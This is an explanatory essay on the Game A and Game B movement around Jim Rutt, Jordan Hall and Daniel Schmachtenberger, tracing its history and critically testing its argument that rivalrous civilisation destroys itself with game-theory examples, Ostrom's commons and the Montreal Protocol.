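# Game A and Game B: the argument that rivalrous civilisation destroys itself, and the proposed alternative

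## What Game A and Game B mean, and where the terms come from

Game A and Game B are names for two kinds of civilisation. Game A is the present one, which the people who coined the term describe as a win-lose competition for power, wealth and status, carried on through large hierarchies such as states and corporations. Game B is the successor they hope for, in which people do not gain at the expense of others or of shared resources. They think Game A must be replaced because its competition grows more destructive as technology grows more powerful, and will eventually destroy a civilisation that continues it.

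The terms come from a small circle around Jim Rutt, an American technology executive who died in May 2026, and Jordan Hall, an entrepreneur who earlier used the surname Greenhall. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes on catastrophic risk, and the theorist Forrest Landry later supplied much of the theory. The circle has set out its ideas in podcasts, a wiki and a few short essays, but never in a founding treatise, and it uses its terms loosely.

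"Game A" has at least three meanings. Hall, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8* (August 2019), put its beginnings near the rise of farming. *A Journey to GameB*, a Wikiversity course adapted from an essay by Rutt, equates it with the status quo of Western civilisation. Rutt, in an interview with the activist Rufus Pollock (Life Itself's *Jim Rutt*), traced it to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia, which historians often link with the system of sovereign states. Hall's dating implies that almost everything since the first cities needs replacing, while the Westphalian dating implies that the trouble lies with the nation-state and modern finance.

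### A party, then a "social operating system"

Rutt's doubts began around 1994, when he was a senior executive at a multinational publisher. In *EP 332 Worldviews*, he recalled concluding that exponential growth on a finite planet is a bad idea, and then that the economic system, particularly advertising, drives that growth. He later ran the internet company Network Solutions, sold it in 2000, and moved to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. There he met Hall, a new trustee.

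The fullest account of what followed is a podcast, Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*. It relies on the two founders' memories years later, and nobody else from the original group speaks in it. Around 2008, after a trustees' meeting, the two men talked for three or four hours and found that they saw society's problems in much the same way. In 2012 Rutt wrote a 64-page document that the group came to call the "Rutt Doc". He described it as a brain dump of problems and possible solutions. Its main effect was to bring people together, first in an email discussion, then in an online forum, and then in person in September 2012, when eight or nine people flew to Staunton, Virginia (spelled "Stanton" in the podcast transcripts), to decide what to do.

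They decided to start a political party, though Rutt admits that none of them knew anything about political parties. The group met about every six weeks, grew to 25 or 30 core members, and launched the Emancipation Party before the end of the year. Its platform included a "citizenship wage" (in effect a universal basic income), a new monetary system, radical transparency and an end to the drug war.

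Game B began as a secondary part of the plan for the party. Hall drew the party on a 24-foot whiteboard, and beside it he drew a ramp, labelled Game B, by which people might get on to it. Over five meetings, the members came to think that Game B mattered more than the party. They thought that passing ten reforms through the existing state would not solve the larger problem, because society's institutions adapt far more slowly than its technology changes. The party faded, and the new aim became what Rutt called a civilisation-level social operating system, meaning all the institutions, habits and values on which a society runs.

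The group broke up after it grew. It tried to build a discussion platform from Reddit's source code, tried to raise philanthropic money, and split into camps. Some members wanted to redesign institutions, while others thought people had to change first, through meditation, therapy, psychedelics and similar "psychotechnologies". Rutt and Hall both now say that each kind of work needs the other, but at the time the argument became bitter, in a community of at most about a hundred people. In 2013 or 2014 Rutt declared "spore mode", meaning that members would scatter with what they had learned, as a fern scatters spores that can lie in the soil for decades. He found it ironic that people designing a civilisation could not hold a group of a hundred together, and said the reason was that they had never discussed governance because they assumed it would emerge.

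### Complicated systems, complex systems and Dunbar's number

During the Staunton meetings, Rutt had asked Hall to lead "Deep Code", a kind of research arm set up to work out what Game A is. Hall continued this work after the break-up. In San Diego he began working with Schmachtenberger and Landry, who had reached similar conclusions by other routes, and the three spent years building a common language. A short post by Schmachtenberger, from June 2018, came out of that period. *Rise of the Emergentsia* (Cooper, 2019) summarises the post as tracing every man-made catastrophic risk to two "generator functions", or underlying causes: rivalry between people and fragility in the systems they build.

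The second of those causes depends on a distinction, used throughout the Game B material, between *complicated* and *complex* systems. A laptop is complicated. Somebody designed it, each part has a fixed job, and it does not repair itself when a part breaks. A forest is complex because its inhabitants adjust to one another without a designer, and it grows back after a fire. Complex systems are also hard to predict, and Rutt said that studying them had mainly taught him to be modest about forecasting what a society will do.

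Hall applies the distinction to societies. He told Denizen that large hierarchies turn people into something like social insects. An ant colony gains numbers by narrowing what each ant can do, and a million more ants give it no new kind of ability. The example is awkward because biologists usually treat ant colonies as a model case of a complex system, one that organises itself with no designer or central command. Hall seems to object to the members' loss of freedom, which a system can impose whether or not anyone designed it.

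The other borrowed idea is Dunbar's number, named after the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who proposed that one person can keep up real relationships with only about 150 others. Rutt cited the finding that bands of hunter-gatherers rarely grew past that size and tended to split as they neared it. Dunbar's estimate relies on extrapolating from the brains of other primates and has a wide margin of error, so 150 is best treated as approximate.

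Hall explains why the limit matters through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. People who play once should cheat. People who expect to meet again can use "tit for tat": cooperate first, then copy the other's last move. Suppose a lone cheat earns 5 points and the victim 0, while mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual cheating earns each 1. Tit for tat then holds up against cheating if the chance of another round is at least two in three. In a small band that chance is close to certainty, and in a crowd of strangers it may be close to nil. But the result depends on whether people expect to meet again, not directly on the size of the group. Among strangers, a court or a credit record can partly replace that expectation, which is roughly how large societies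 have managed.

Hall combined these pieces into the history of Game A that he told on The Jim Rutt Show. In his account, human bands spent tens of thousands of years moving on whenever an area became crowded. Once the good land was full, the main pressure on a group came from other groups, and some developed a new combination of hierarchy, writing and intensive farming. This combination had to solve three problems: how to live off nature, how to beat rival groups, and how to stop members from cheating one another once the population had outgrown Dunbar's number. Societies that had it could outgrow and defeat any band. Hall warned that much of this history was rough and that a sizeable part was probably wrong. It still makes Game B's task clear, which is to find a way for large numbers of people to live together without collapsing, as Game A is predicted to, or being conquered, as the bands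 were.

The Staunton group had fewer members than Dunbar's number and still broke up, so keeping a group small is not enough to hold it together. Its members lived far apart and did much of their arguing online, so its breakup is little evidence of how villages would fare.

### The revival, and the trouble with defining Game B

The term came back into use around 2018, without much help from its inventors. Hall thought that the biologist Bret Weinstein, an associate of the group, had mentioned the idea on Joe Rogan's podcast. People who searched for it found a Facebook group that Rutt had set up in 2014 for old members. The group had been getting about one post a month, but it soon had several thousand members. Hall praised strangers for carrying on the work unprompted in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP26 Jordan Hall on the Game B Emergence* (2019). But he told Denizen that people with a talent for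 marketing had turned it into pop music, and that he had essentially no connection with the movement.

In the 2019 conversation, Hall also set out two formulations that enthusiasts still repeat. The first is that Game B means developing the capacity "to navigate complexity without resorting to complicated systems". That means responding to a changing world with skill and judgement rather than adding another layer of rules and offices, as happens in Game A. The second is that Game B is "a meta-protocol for hyper-collaboration". A protocol is a set of shared rules that lets separate parties deal with each other without a common boss, as the internet's basic protocols do for computers. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hall gave the example of a woman in Toronto working with a team in Bulgaria on exactly what he will need in six weeks. Nobody has planned this, but when the need comes, a couple of conversations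 lead him to them. Open-source programmers already work in a somewhat similar way.

Rutt contributed a list of four fundamentals. Game B is to be self-organised, network-oriented, decentralised and *metastable*, which *A Journey to GameB* uses to mean that it keeps adapting but remains recognisably itself for a few hundred years or more. These fundamentals are not enough to distinguish Game B from Game A, because a cut-throat market with no one in charge meets the first three and nobody can check the fourth for centuries. The essay also names aims, including dignity, security from want and a life in which honesty no longer puts people at a disadvantage, but these are hoped-for results rather than ways of producing them. The distinction therefore depends on Schmachtenberger's requirement that nobody should profit from another's loss.

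Hall told Denizen that a definition misleads people who want to be done with thinking, because they learn the words and suppose they understand the idea. He prefers to offer several descriptions and let the listener work out what they have in common. The Game B wiki also describes the idea in several ways. Rowson (2026), in *Howdy on the other side*, a tribute to Rutt, quotes nine of the wiki's statements, including one that calls Game B the theoretically optimal condition for creative collaboration.

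Without a definition, Game B is very hard to test. If it simply means the best condition for collaboration, no failed project can count against it, because the failure proves that the project was not Game B. Hall's remark that everyone is already playing Game B, most of them "at level zero", has the opposite fault and excludes nothing. Laurenson (2026), a friend of the movement, recalled in *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building* that the talk in Game B circles was often so abstract that it exasperated her. Rutt seems to have accepted this criticism, and according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt* he was working on a Game B book until his death.

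### Rutt's stages, and what became of them

The sequence of stages in *A Journey to GameB* is the closest the programme comes to a testable prediction. The wording and dates below come from the Wikiversity adaptation, which may differ from Rutt's original.

| Stage | What it consists of | Date |
|---|---|---|
| PreB | Individuals get ready and work on separate parts, such as schooling, food or finance | The present (2021) |
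| ProtoB | Communities of ten people or more try to live a whole Game B life, each by its own formula | First ones in 2021 or 2022 |
| EarlyB | A territory of two or three million people, with no nation-state in authority over its communities | About 2045 |
| GameB | Hundreds of millions of people, who make almost all their own goods and services | About 2090 |

The essay calls these dates extremely crude and assumes that no hemisphere-scale catastrophe intervenes. Everything depends on the ProtoBs, which might consist of face-to-face units called "Dunbars", of up to 150 adults, that would look after local matters such as housing and food. A ProtoB could run its own school but still send the seriously ill to an ordinary hospital, and it would buy its computer chips from Game A for a long time. Rutt expected many ProtoBs to fail. He told Denizen that they would differ from eco-villages by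 trading, exchanging members and comparing results from the beginning, so that the arrangements that worked could spread.

The next step is the weakest. For EarlyB to exist, some state must lose or give up its authority over a territory. The essay suggests this could happen through state failure, capture of the government by Game B sympathisers, or revolution, but gives no reason to expect any of these by 2045.

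The best-documented attempt at a ProtoB is the Future Thinkers Smart Village in the mountains of British Columbia, which joined an incubator that Rutt helped to run. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 018*, its founders, the podcasters Euvie Ivanova and Mike Gilliland, described a 107-acre property that would start with at most twelve residents and hold no more than fifty adults. They were still trying to borrow two million Canadian dollars, most of it to buy the land. Newcomers would live there on trial for some months, a practice that Rutt said had worked fairly well in Israeli kibbutzim. Residents would govern themselves by sitting in a circle and talking, and formal rules could come later. Rutt thought that reasonable for fewer than twenty people, though his own group had failed because of a similar assumption.

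All of that was a plan. In May 2023, after the first ProtoBs were due, Rutt was still explaining in Mindplex's *Jim Rutt Explains How Housing Might Work In “Proto B” Communities* (2023) how investment trusts might one day pay for their housing. The 2026 tributes to him by Rowson, Laurenson and Life Itself do not name any community that was up and running, though tributes would not necessarily mention one.

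## Why Game A is said to destroy itself

Founding villages to replace a civilisation makes sense only if nobody can repair the civilisation that already exists. Schmachtenberger supplied the main argument that nobody can. Its shortest form, in Civilization Emerging's *How Not to Go Extinct*, takes up a few lines, and it breaks down into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivalrous play causes harm. A person, company or country gets ahead at the expense of others, or of shared things such as air and fish stocks.
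2. Technology multiplies the harm. Each technology helps to build the next, so the multiplying goes on.
3. Nobody can withdraw the technology.
4. The world is finite and can absorb only so much harm.
5. Therefore either rivalry ends or civilisation does.

Schmachtenberger alternates between a weak and a strong form of the first premise. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7* (2019), he defines a rivalrous game as one in which a group's success *can* come at the expense of others, but later in the conversation he says that such games necessarily cause harm. The argument depends on this stronger claim, which the definition doesn't support. On another podcast, Future Thinkers, he reasoned that the players count only a few things as winning, so damage to everything else doesn't count against them. That is true of many wars and many mines, but when two bakers compete on the same street,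 the usual result is cheaper bread and perhaps one closed shop.

### Lions, gazelles and trawlers

Animals also compete, but they have not wrecked the planet. Schmachtenberger's explanation, which he credits partly to Landry, is that evolution keeps competitors roughly evenly matched. Mutations occur at similar rates in lions and gazelles. If some lions become a little faster, they catch the slower gazelles, the faster gazelles breed, and the herd speeds up too. Lions as a species would also die out without gazelles, even though each lion is the enemy of the gazelle it is chasing.

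Toolmaking removes that balance. Someone who understands why a sharp stone cuts can immediately make a sharper one and teach others to do the same, while prey can adapt only as their genes change. Schmachtenberger compares this to lions suddenly becoming a thousand times faster, which would let them eat all the gazelles and then leave them to starve. Fish cannot evolve fast enough to escape a trawler with a mile-long net. Hunger also did not limit human numbers the way it limits other predators, because people who had overhunted one region made new tools and clothes and moved to the next.

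Nature is less balanced than the story implies. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, Schmachtenberger himself says that an invasive species can devastate an ecosystem in which it did not evolve, and it needs no technology for that beyond a means of getting there. The story also treats the gap between people and wildlife like the gap between rival states. The gap with wildlife keeps growing because gazelles cannot copy a rifle. But rival states can copy each other's weapons, and Schmachtenberger says they do, so their relative power may stay fairly level while their total power rises. This makes war between them an arms race rather than a case of the runaway lion.

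### Fragile systems, and how many causes there are

Schmachtenberger's first generator function is rivalry multiplied by technology. His second, described in Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, is that complicated systems take over the complex ones they depend on. As people turn more of the living world into houses, roads and power grids, more of what they rely on cannot repair itself, and its parts depend increasingly on one another. Industry also runs in what he calls open loops, using up materials at one end and piling up waste at the other, which weakens the forests and seas that could once recover by themselves.

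He gives only two there, but in the 2019 interview he speaks of three, without numbering them clearly. The third seems to be that breaking things is easier than building them. He then adds that narrow solutions can cause new problems. His examples are the plough, which ended local famines but later turned land into desert, and the car engine, which rid cities of horse dung but brought oil spills and climate change. He argues that checking that an invention is safe takes vastly more work than inventing it, and he calls the check "NP hard". Computer scientists use that term only for precisely stated problems, and he does not state one, so it is best read as a metaphor.

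He also told Rutt that he could prove the three functions account for every catastrophic risk, but that they didn't have time for the proof. The proof matters because he rejects work on single dangers, such as climate change or a world war, because he thinks another danger will soon follow. Without it, his claim that fixing the generator functions would remove every catastrophic risk is a conjecture.

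### The polluted lake and the carbon tax

On this account, rivalry does its worst damage through multipolar traps, in which each party must do something that harms everyone because those who refrain lose to those who don't. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) popularised the idea. *Moloch Hasn't Won*, by the blogger Zvi, retells one of its examples, in which a group of fishermen would all gain from using filters but cannot punish those who don't use them.

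In an invented example, five people use a lake. Each saves 3 by dumping waste in it, but every user, including the polluter, loses 1 for each person who pollutes. Whatever the others do, a user who starts polluting gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. All five therefore pollute and end at 3 − 5 = −2 each, when they would have been at 0 with a clean lake. A single user who refused to pollute would do even worse, ending at −4 while the four polluters ended at −1. Charging each polluter more than 2 would remove the incentive to pollute, if somebody could enforce the charge.

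Rutt, who said he was arguing a position he might not hold, proposed charges of this kind. He proposed replacing many detailed regulations with a few powerful taxes, including a carbon tax starting at $50 a ton and rising by $10 a year to $200, and a 200 per cent tax on advertising. He would also reduce the influence of money on politics. He cited Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who researched how communities manage commons such as shared pastures and water, and noted that the commons she studied survive inside an ordinary competitive economy.

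Schmachtenberger called this programme "formally impossible". He argued that a market cannot escape its own traps, so people create a state with the power to force everyone to stop. But the judges, politicians and lobbyists who run the state have careers and incomes to protect. Companies that would lose from a law fund the campaign against it or threaten to move abroad. He described economics as "deeper than law" in the stack of power. States are also caught in a trap with one another, because a country that taxes carbon is at an economic disadvantage to one that does not. Rutt suggested a tariff on goods from countries without the tax. Schmachtenberger replied that Brazil or Russia would go on buying from China, and that voters in the taxing country would see their country falling behind and demand repeal. He did not address Ostrom in his reply.

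In the lake example, the objection requires the users to differ. If all five are alike, a charge that everyone pays leaves them all better off, and nobody has a reason to campaign against it. But suppose one of them is a factory that saves 10 by polluting. When everyone pollutes, the factory ends at +5 and the other four at −2 each. Under a complete ban, the factory would lose 5 and the others would gain 2 each, or 8 in all. The factory has more at stake than any single opponent and does not need to organise anybody. Rutt recognised the point from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that small groups with a strong interest tend to beat large groups with a weak one.

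Events since 2019 have given both men some support. The European Union has introduced the tariff that Rutt described, and importers of steel, cement and some other goods began to incur its carbon charge in January 2026. In support of Schmachtenberger, Australia had already repealed its carbon price in 2014, after two years, and Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge in 2025. The ways he said such laws fail are real, but they make reform difficult and easy to reverse rather than formally impossible.

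### Hall's account: strangers, hierarchy and collapse

Hall reaches the same conclusion from the problem of cheating. He told Denizen that once a group outgrows Dunbar's number, its members cannot remember enough about one another to keep playing tit for tat, and they gradually move towards "always defect".

The standard condition for cooperation is easy to derive. Call the reward for mutual cooperation R, the payoff for cheating a cooperator T, and the payoff when both cheat P. Suppose that one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, and that after each round there is a probability d of another. A cooperator can expect R/(1 − d) in total. A cheat gets T once and P from then on, or T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation pays if

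d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs from the tit-for-tat example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The threshold for tit for tat is higher, at two in three, because that strategy forgives and so is a weaker threat. The threshold for the lake is also 0.5 (T = 2, R = 0, P = −2), so five neighbours who expect to go on sharing it could keep it clean without a tax.

Anonymity weakens the threat, because a cheat may escape notice. If a cheat is exposed only with probability q, cooperation under the same payoffs requires q to be at least (1 − d)/d. When d, the chance of another round, is 0.9, exposure one time in nine is enough. So cooperation can survive in groups of more than 150 if institutions expose even a modest share of cheats, whereas Hall's talk of a sudden "phase transition" suggests that it collapses at the 151st person.

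Hall would answer that such institutions are exactly what Game A consists of, and that they wear out. Large societies replace personal knowledge with formal roles: a citizen deals with a policeman or a priest without knowing the man. That is how they outgrew the bands, which they absorbed or forced to become hierarchies too. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hall gave three causes that bring every such society down:

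- **Cheating from within.** Families and cliques find gaps in the rules, officials add more rules, and the additions open new gaps. Hall's example is the Chinese dynasties, which in his telling worked well for three or four generations until some group, such as the palace eunuchs, learned to play the system.
- **Rising costs.** Here Hall follows the archaeologist Joseph Tainter. A society solves its problems by adding specialists and equipment, the easy gains run out, and the upkeep remains. Early oil drillers in Pennsylvania needed little more than a shovel and a bucket, in Hall's version, and their successors need deep-water platforms.
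- **Rivals outside.** The Germanic peoples on Rome's border spent generations borrowing the best Roman techniques while Rome decayed.

He adds exponential technology as a "plus one". Earlier collapses were regional, and people elsewhere kept much of what a fallen society had learned. A collapse now would be global, and far more people could do serious damage while it happened.

The claim that every society eventually falls is almost impossible to refute, because a society that still stands may fall later. But Hall once made a prediction with a date. In August 2019 he described China, with its social credit system, as perhaps the last gasp of Game A, and said that if his model was right, China would collapse within about seven years. That period ended in August 2026, and China has not collapsed. One missed forecast does not disprove the theory, but the theory failed the clearest test Hall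 offered.

### Status, shopping and sociopaths

People keep playing Game A, even if it harms most of them, partly because status and wealth work among strangers, who can recognise them from a job title or a car. Rank is also rivalrous, since one person can move up only if somebody else moves down.

Schmachtenberger puts more weight on selling. He told Future Thinkers that a company earns most from a customer who can never have enough, so it profits from manufacturing demand and from addiction. Advertising spreads discontent and offers a purchase as the remedy. People then work and borrow to keep up, and the economy comes to depend on this. The argument fits cigarettes and fast food better than most of what households pay for, such as rent, heating and medicine, but it does explain why Rutt wanted to tax advertising so heavily.

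Schmachtenberger argues that hierarchies favour people who enjoy power and do not mind deceiving others, because each promotion is a contest that someone else loses. In a small tribe, he says, the same conduct brings punishment because everyone can see it. Even a kind ruler must satisfy the lieutenants who could overthrow him before he can attend to anyone else. Schmachtenberger put sociopaths at 3 to 5 per cent of people in developed countries and 30 per cent of senior executives in the largest American companies. Rutt guessed 0.5 to 2 per cent of people in any society, and 10 per cent or more of top executives.

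Researchers have found lower figures for executives. Psychologists mostly measure psychopathy, a related trait, and the result depends heavily on the test. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled surveys of the general population in 2021 and found a rate of 4.5 per cent across all tests, but 1.2 per cent on the strictest and best-established one. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) applied that test to 203 American managers and professionals whose companies had picked them for development programmes, and about 4 per cent reached the usual threshold. That is higher than the 1.2 per cent in the general population, as Schmachtenberger's theory predicts, but it comes from one small sample and is far below 30 per cent.

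By a rough calculation, if 1 per cent of recruits are psychopaths and they are twice as likely as everyone else to win each promotion, they make up about 24 per cent of those who remain after five promotions. They would reach 4 per cent if they were only a third more likely to be promoted each time. The evidence fits a mild bias in who rises, which is a weaker claim than Schmachtenberger's "world run by sociopaths". Rutt argued that Game B would also need defences against sociopaths, because anthropologists find them in practically every society.

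### Does the conclusion follow?

Suppose that harm starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, and that the world can absorb 100. Harm crosses the limit after about 66 years. Doubling the limit to 200 delays this by only ten years, which is why small repairs look hopeless to anyone who accepts the premises.

Harm reaches the limit later, or never, if it grows more slowly than power. If cleaner methods halve the harm done by each unit of power every decade, total harm stays at 1 indefinitely. If they cut that harm per unit by 30 per cent a decade, total harm crosses the limit after about 137 years. The limit can also rise, as it does when a town builds a sewage works. And if laws or treaties restrain rivalry, harm may level off below the limit.

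Schmachtenberger doubts that cleaner methods will solve the problem. When people become 20 per cent more efficient with energy, he says, they find new uses for it and end up consuming more, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. That sometimes happens, but economists more often find that new uses offset only part of the saving. Britain has roughly halved its greenhouse emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown by more than half. But part of that fall came from factories moving abroad, and world emissions have kept rising.

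The weakest step is the last, from "rivalry must not exceed the limit" to "rivalry must end". Schmachtenberger's own comparison of a sociopath to a cancer cell counts against it. He says that such cells appear in the body all the time and do little harm because their neighbours repair or kill them, which means a healthy body limits these cells without eliminating them. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that cooperation can win if people are 95 per cent selfish rather than wholly selfish. That would not be enough in the lake example. A user who gave the other four users' losses a twentieth of the weight of his own would weigh a loss of only 0.2 against his gain of 2. To hold back, he would have to give their losses at least half the weight of his own, or be bound by a rule.

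### Where rivals have held back

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes many such rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 regulation forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alp than they could feed through the winter. Farmers around Valencia have shared irrigation water for centuries under officials they elect. Users watched one another, started with small fines, and kept outsiders out. The commons in Ostrom's study supported between 50 and 15,000 people, so the largest were about a hundred times Dunbar's number. A defender of Schmachtenberger can reply that Ostrom also recorded failures, and that nobody can keep others from using the atmosphere or get to know everyone who uses it.

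The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is harder to dismiss because it covers the whole atmosphere. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals, used mainly in refrigeration and spray cans, that were destroying the ozone layer. They barred trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, set up a fund to help poorer countries, and have eliminated about 99 per cent of production and use. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040. When emissions of one banned chemical rose again in the 2010s, scientists used monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. The treaty is evidence against both the third premise and the "formally impossible" claim, because the world withdrew a profitable technology.

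The defender replies that this was an easy case because few companies made the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. Fossil fuels have far more producers and uses. Some of the substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, as one would expect from Schmachtenberger's point about narrow solutions. In 2016, governments amended the same treaty to cut those substitutes too.

Both sides worry most about nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, and the world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. Skeptic's *Mutually Understood Deterrence (MUD)* takes the long peace as evidence that deterrence largely works. Hall agrees that humanity has "dodged that bullet" so far, but he argues on The Jim Rutt Show that gene editing and similar tools are putting comparable power within reach of criminal groups, which are harder to deter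 than governments. Arms control specialists also doubt that deterrence will keep working on governments. It assumes rational leaders, and NTI, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, thinks nobody can now count on that. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks another eighty years without a failure is too much to expect.

Eighty years without nuclear war are weaker evidence of a low risk than they seem. If the risk were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through eighty years would still be about 45 per cent. The record shows that rivals can restrain themselves for a long time, but not that the yearly risk is low enough to live with for centuries.

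Research on the collapse of past societies gives Hall partial support. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that, across hundreds of premodern states, the risk that a state would end rose steeply for about its first two hundred years and then levelled off. The rise fits Hall's picture of slow decay, but the levelling off does not suggest a fixed lifespan. Rutt cited Easter Island, one of the best-known stories of ecological suicide, as a society that ran into its limits, but Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported in 2024 that the genomes of fifteen islanders showed no population crash before Europeans arrived.

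Hall would reply that earlier states are poor guides because most people could keep farming when one fell. He estimates that pre-industrial methods could now feed only about a billion of the world's eight billion people. His argument concerns how terrible a global collapse would be, not how likely one is.

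## How Game B is meant to work: anti-rivalry, omni-win choices and coherence

The cattle rules at Törbel restrained farmers who could have gained by taking more than their share of the pasture. Schmachtenberger wants a society in which nobody can gain that way. He sorts relationships by how one person's gain affects another. In a rivalrous relationship, my gain is your loss. In a non-rivalrous one, my gain makes no difference to you, and in an anti-rivalrous one, you gain too. He told The Jim Rutt Show that a civilisation needs anti-rivalry, and that removing the conflict is not enough.

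Economists use similar words for goods. A sandwich is a rival good, because only one person can eat it, and a radio broadcast is non-rival, because one more listener takes nothing from the others. The political scientist Steven Weber, in *The Success of Open Source* (2004), called some software "antirival" because it becomes more valuable as more people use it. Even people who contribute no code help make it a standard, and a few of them report faults. But companies can compete ruthlessly to supply an antirival good, as telephone companies once did, so an abundance of such goods would not by itself make people anti-rivalrous.

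### Choices that everyone gains from

Schmachtenberger calls a choice omni-considerate if the person making it considers everything it will affect. The aim is an omni-win, in which everyone affected gains. He defended this on Future Thinkers as enlightened self-interest, because people who pollute the air also breathe it and people who beat a rival make an enemy. There he asked only that choices move towards benefiting everyone. The essay *rise of the emergentsia 2 feeling gobschmacht about the phase shift* quotes a stricter rule of his, under which the system may "at no points" reward win-lose behaviour. A society could plausibly move towards benefiting everyone, but an absolute ban would rule out even ordinary competition, such as two people applying for the same job.

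The nearest idea in economics is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A change that gives four people 1 each and leaves a fifth where she was is a Pareto improvement but not an omni-win. A change that gives four people 10 each and takes 1 from the fifth is neither, but it becomes both if the four give her more than 1 out of their gains.

Both tests start from what people have now, which protects whoever is already ahead. Freeing slaves failed both tests because the slaveholders lost. Game B would also fail if today's owners lost by it, but Schmachtenberger argues that they would gain. Even a billionaire cannot buy the best phone that science could make, because rival companies own different parts of the technology, and cannot buy safety from a world war. Rutt doubted that the investor Peter Thiel would agree. Foresight Institute's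 *SKIM THE MANUAL* points out that people may also turn down a gain, out of envy or a sense of unfairness, if someone else gains much more.

To find omni-wins, Schmachtenberger would have groups list what matters to everyone before they look for a solution. In his example, commuters propose a bridge that would destroy a habitat for owls. A vote makes enemies of the commuters and the owls' defenders, and something people value suffers whichever side wins. If the group instead started with what both sides value, it might put the bridge elsewhere, or find that the bridge is unnecessary because all the traffic serves one company that could move its offices.

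Good mediators already work this way, and they often find options that a vote would miss. But sometimes no such option exists, as when two patients need the same liver. Schmachtenberger gives no rule for these cases. Waiting for unanimity is a poor rule, because it gives each objector a veto and doing nothing also harms people. From 1652 a single deputy could break up a session of the Polish parliament and cancel its work. Foreign powers bribed deputies to do this, and Poland abolished the veto only in 1791, shortly before its neighbours finished dividing up the country.

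### Shopping carts, cars and studios

Schmachtenberger told Rutt that he knew of no way to make any of this work as long as there is private property. If you own a drill, I can't use it, even when you aren't using it. Sellers also profit from keeping things scarce, for instance by charging for each copy of a program that costs nothing to copy.

His model for the alternative is the shopping cart. A shop with 10,000 customers a month might need only about 220 carts, enough to cover its busiest hour and any carts under repair, and no customer resents another for taking one. He would treat cars the same way, with people calling one from a common fleet and a shared digital ledger like a blockchain replacing a profit-taking company such as Uber. With no rival manufacturers, nobody would spend money on marketing or design cars to go out of date. He denies that this is Marxism and compares it to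 the body, where the bones store calcium for any organ that needs it. *rise of the emergentsia 2* compares it to "library socialism". The comparison is apt, although libraries also have waiting lists and fines.

Shared carts are only non-rivalrous. Anti-rivalry is supposed to come from what people do with their access to shared resources. Someone with free transport, schooling and a music studio would make music and add it to the commons, so other people would benefit from her having the studio. Since everyone could use everything, owning things would bring no prestige, and people would become known for what they contribute.

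Schmachtenberger estimates that a common fleet would need about a twentieth of today's vehicles, even allowing for peak hours and maintenance. He probably based this on another of his figures, that a car sits idle 95 per cent of the time. But that is an average over day and night, and a fleet has to be large enough for the morning rush. In 2015 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, simulated replacing every car in Lisbon with shared self-driving ones. The city needed about a tenth of its cars if passengers shared rides and the metro kept running. Without ride-sharing or a metro, it needed nearly a quarter, and the total distance driven rose by almost 90 per cent, partly because cars travelled empty between passengers.

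Even cutting the number of cars to a tenth would free a huge amount of parking space. The saving in metal would be smaller, because a car that does the work of ten covers about ten times the distance each year and so wears out much sooner. Sharing saves materials mainly where private cars now rust or go out of fashion before they wear out.

### Why shared benefit does not end free-riding

Suppose that making a tool takes 3 units of effort and gives each of five people, including the maker, a benefit worth 1 unit. The group gains 5 units for 3 units of effort, so the tool is worth making, but the maker ends at −2. If all five people make one, each ends at 5 − 3 = 2. If one of them then stops while the others continue, that person ends at 4. Each tool benefits everybody, so the group fully meets Schmachtenberger's standard of anti-rivalry, but each person still does best by letting the others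 work. Anti-rivalry makes people want the others to contribute without giving them a reason to contribute themselves.

Schmachtenberger expects people to contribute because they enjoy it and want recognition. He thinks only people the present system has damaged want to watch television all day. The problem disappears if the maker's enjoyment is worth more than 2, which is probably true of a lot of music and some software, but less true of maintenance. Until 2014, OpenSSL, the free encryption program that a large share of websites used, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. That year, researchers found a flaw in it that could expose passwords across much of the web.

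The group can also split the cost. If each of the five bears 0.6, each ends up 0.4 ahead, which is an omni-win. But splitting it requires a payment or a rule, and someone to enforce it.

Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, sets out what such rules do. Bruns is a sociologist who advises on irrigation, and he treats dilemmas over shared resources as simple games between two people. Each game depends only on how a player ranks the four possible outcomes, with 4 the best:

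| Game | Both cooperate | I cheat a cooperator | Both cheat | I cooperate with a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Concord | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A fine for cheating, or a reward for cooperating, can swap the ranks of each player's top two outcomes and turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, hunters can catch a stag together, or each can leave and settle for a rabbit. Nobody wants to cheat a partner who stays, but anyone who doubts his partner will go for the rabbit. Swapping the bottom two ranks as well produces Concord, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. Schmachtenberger wants roughly this for a whole civilisation.

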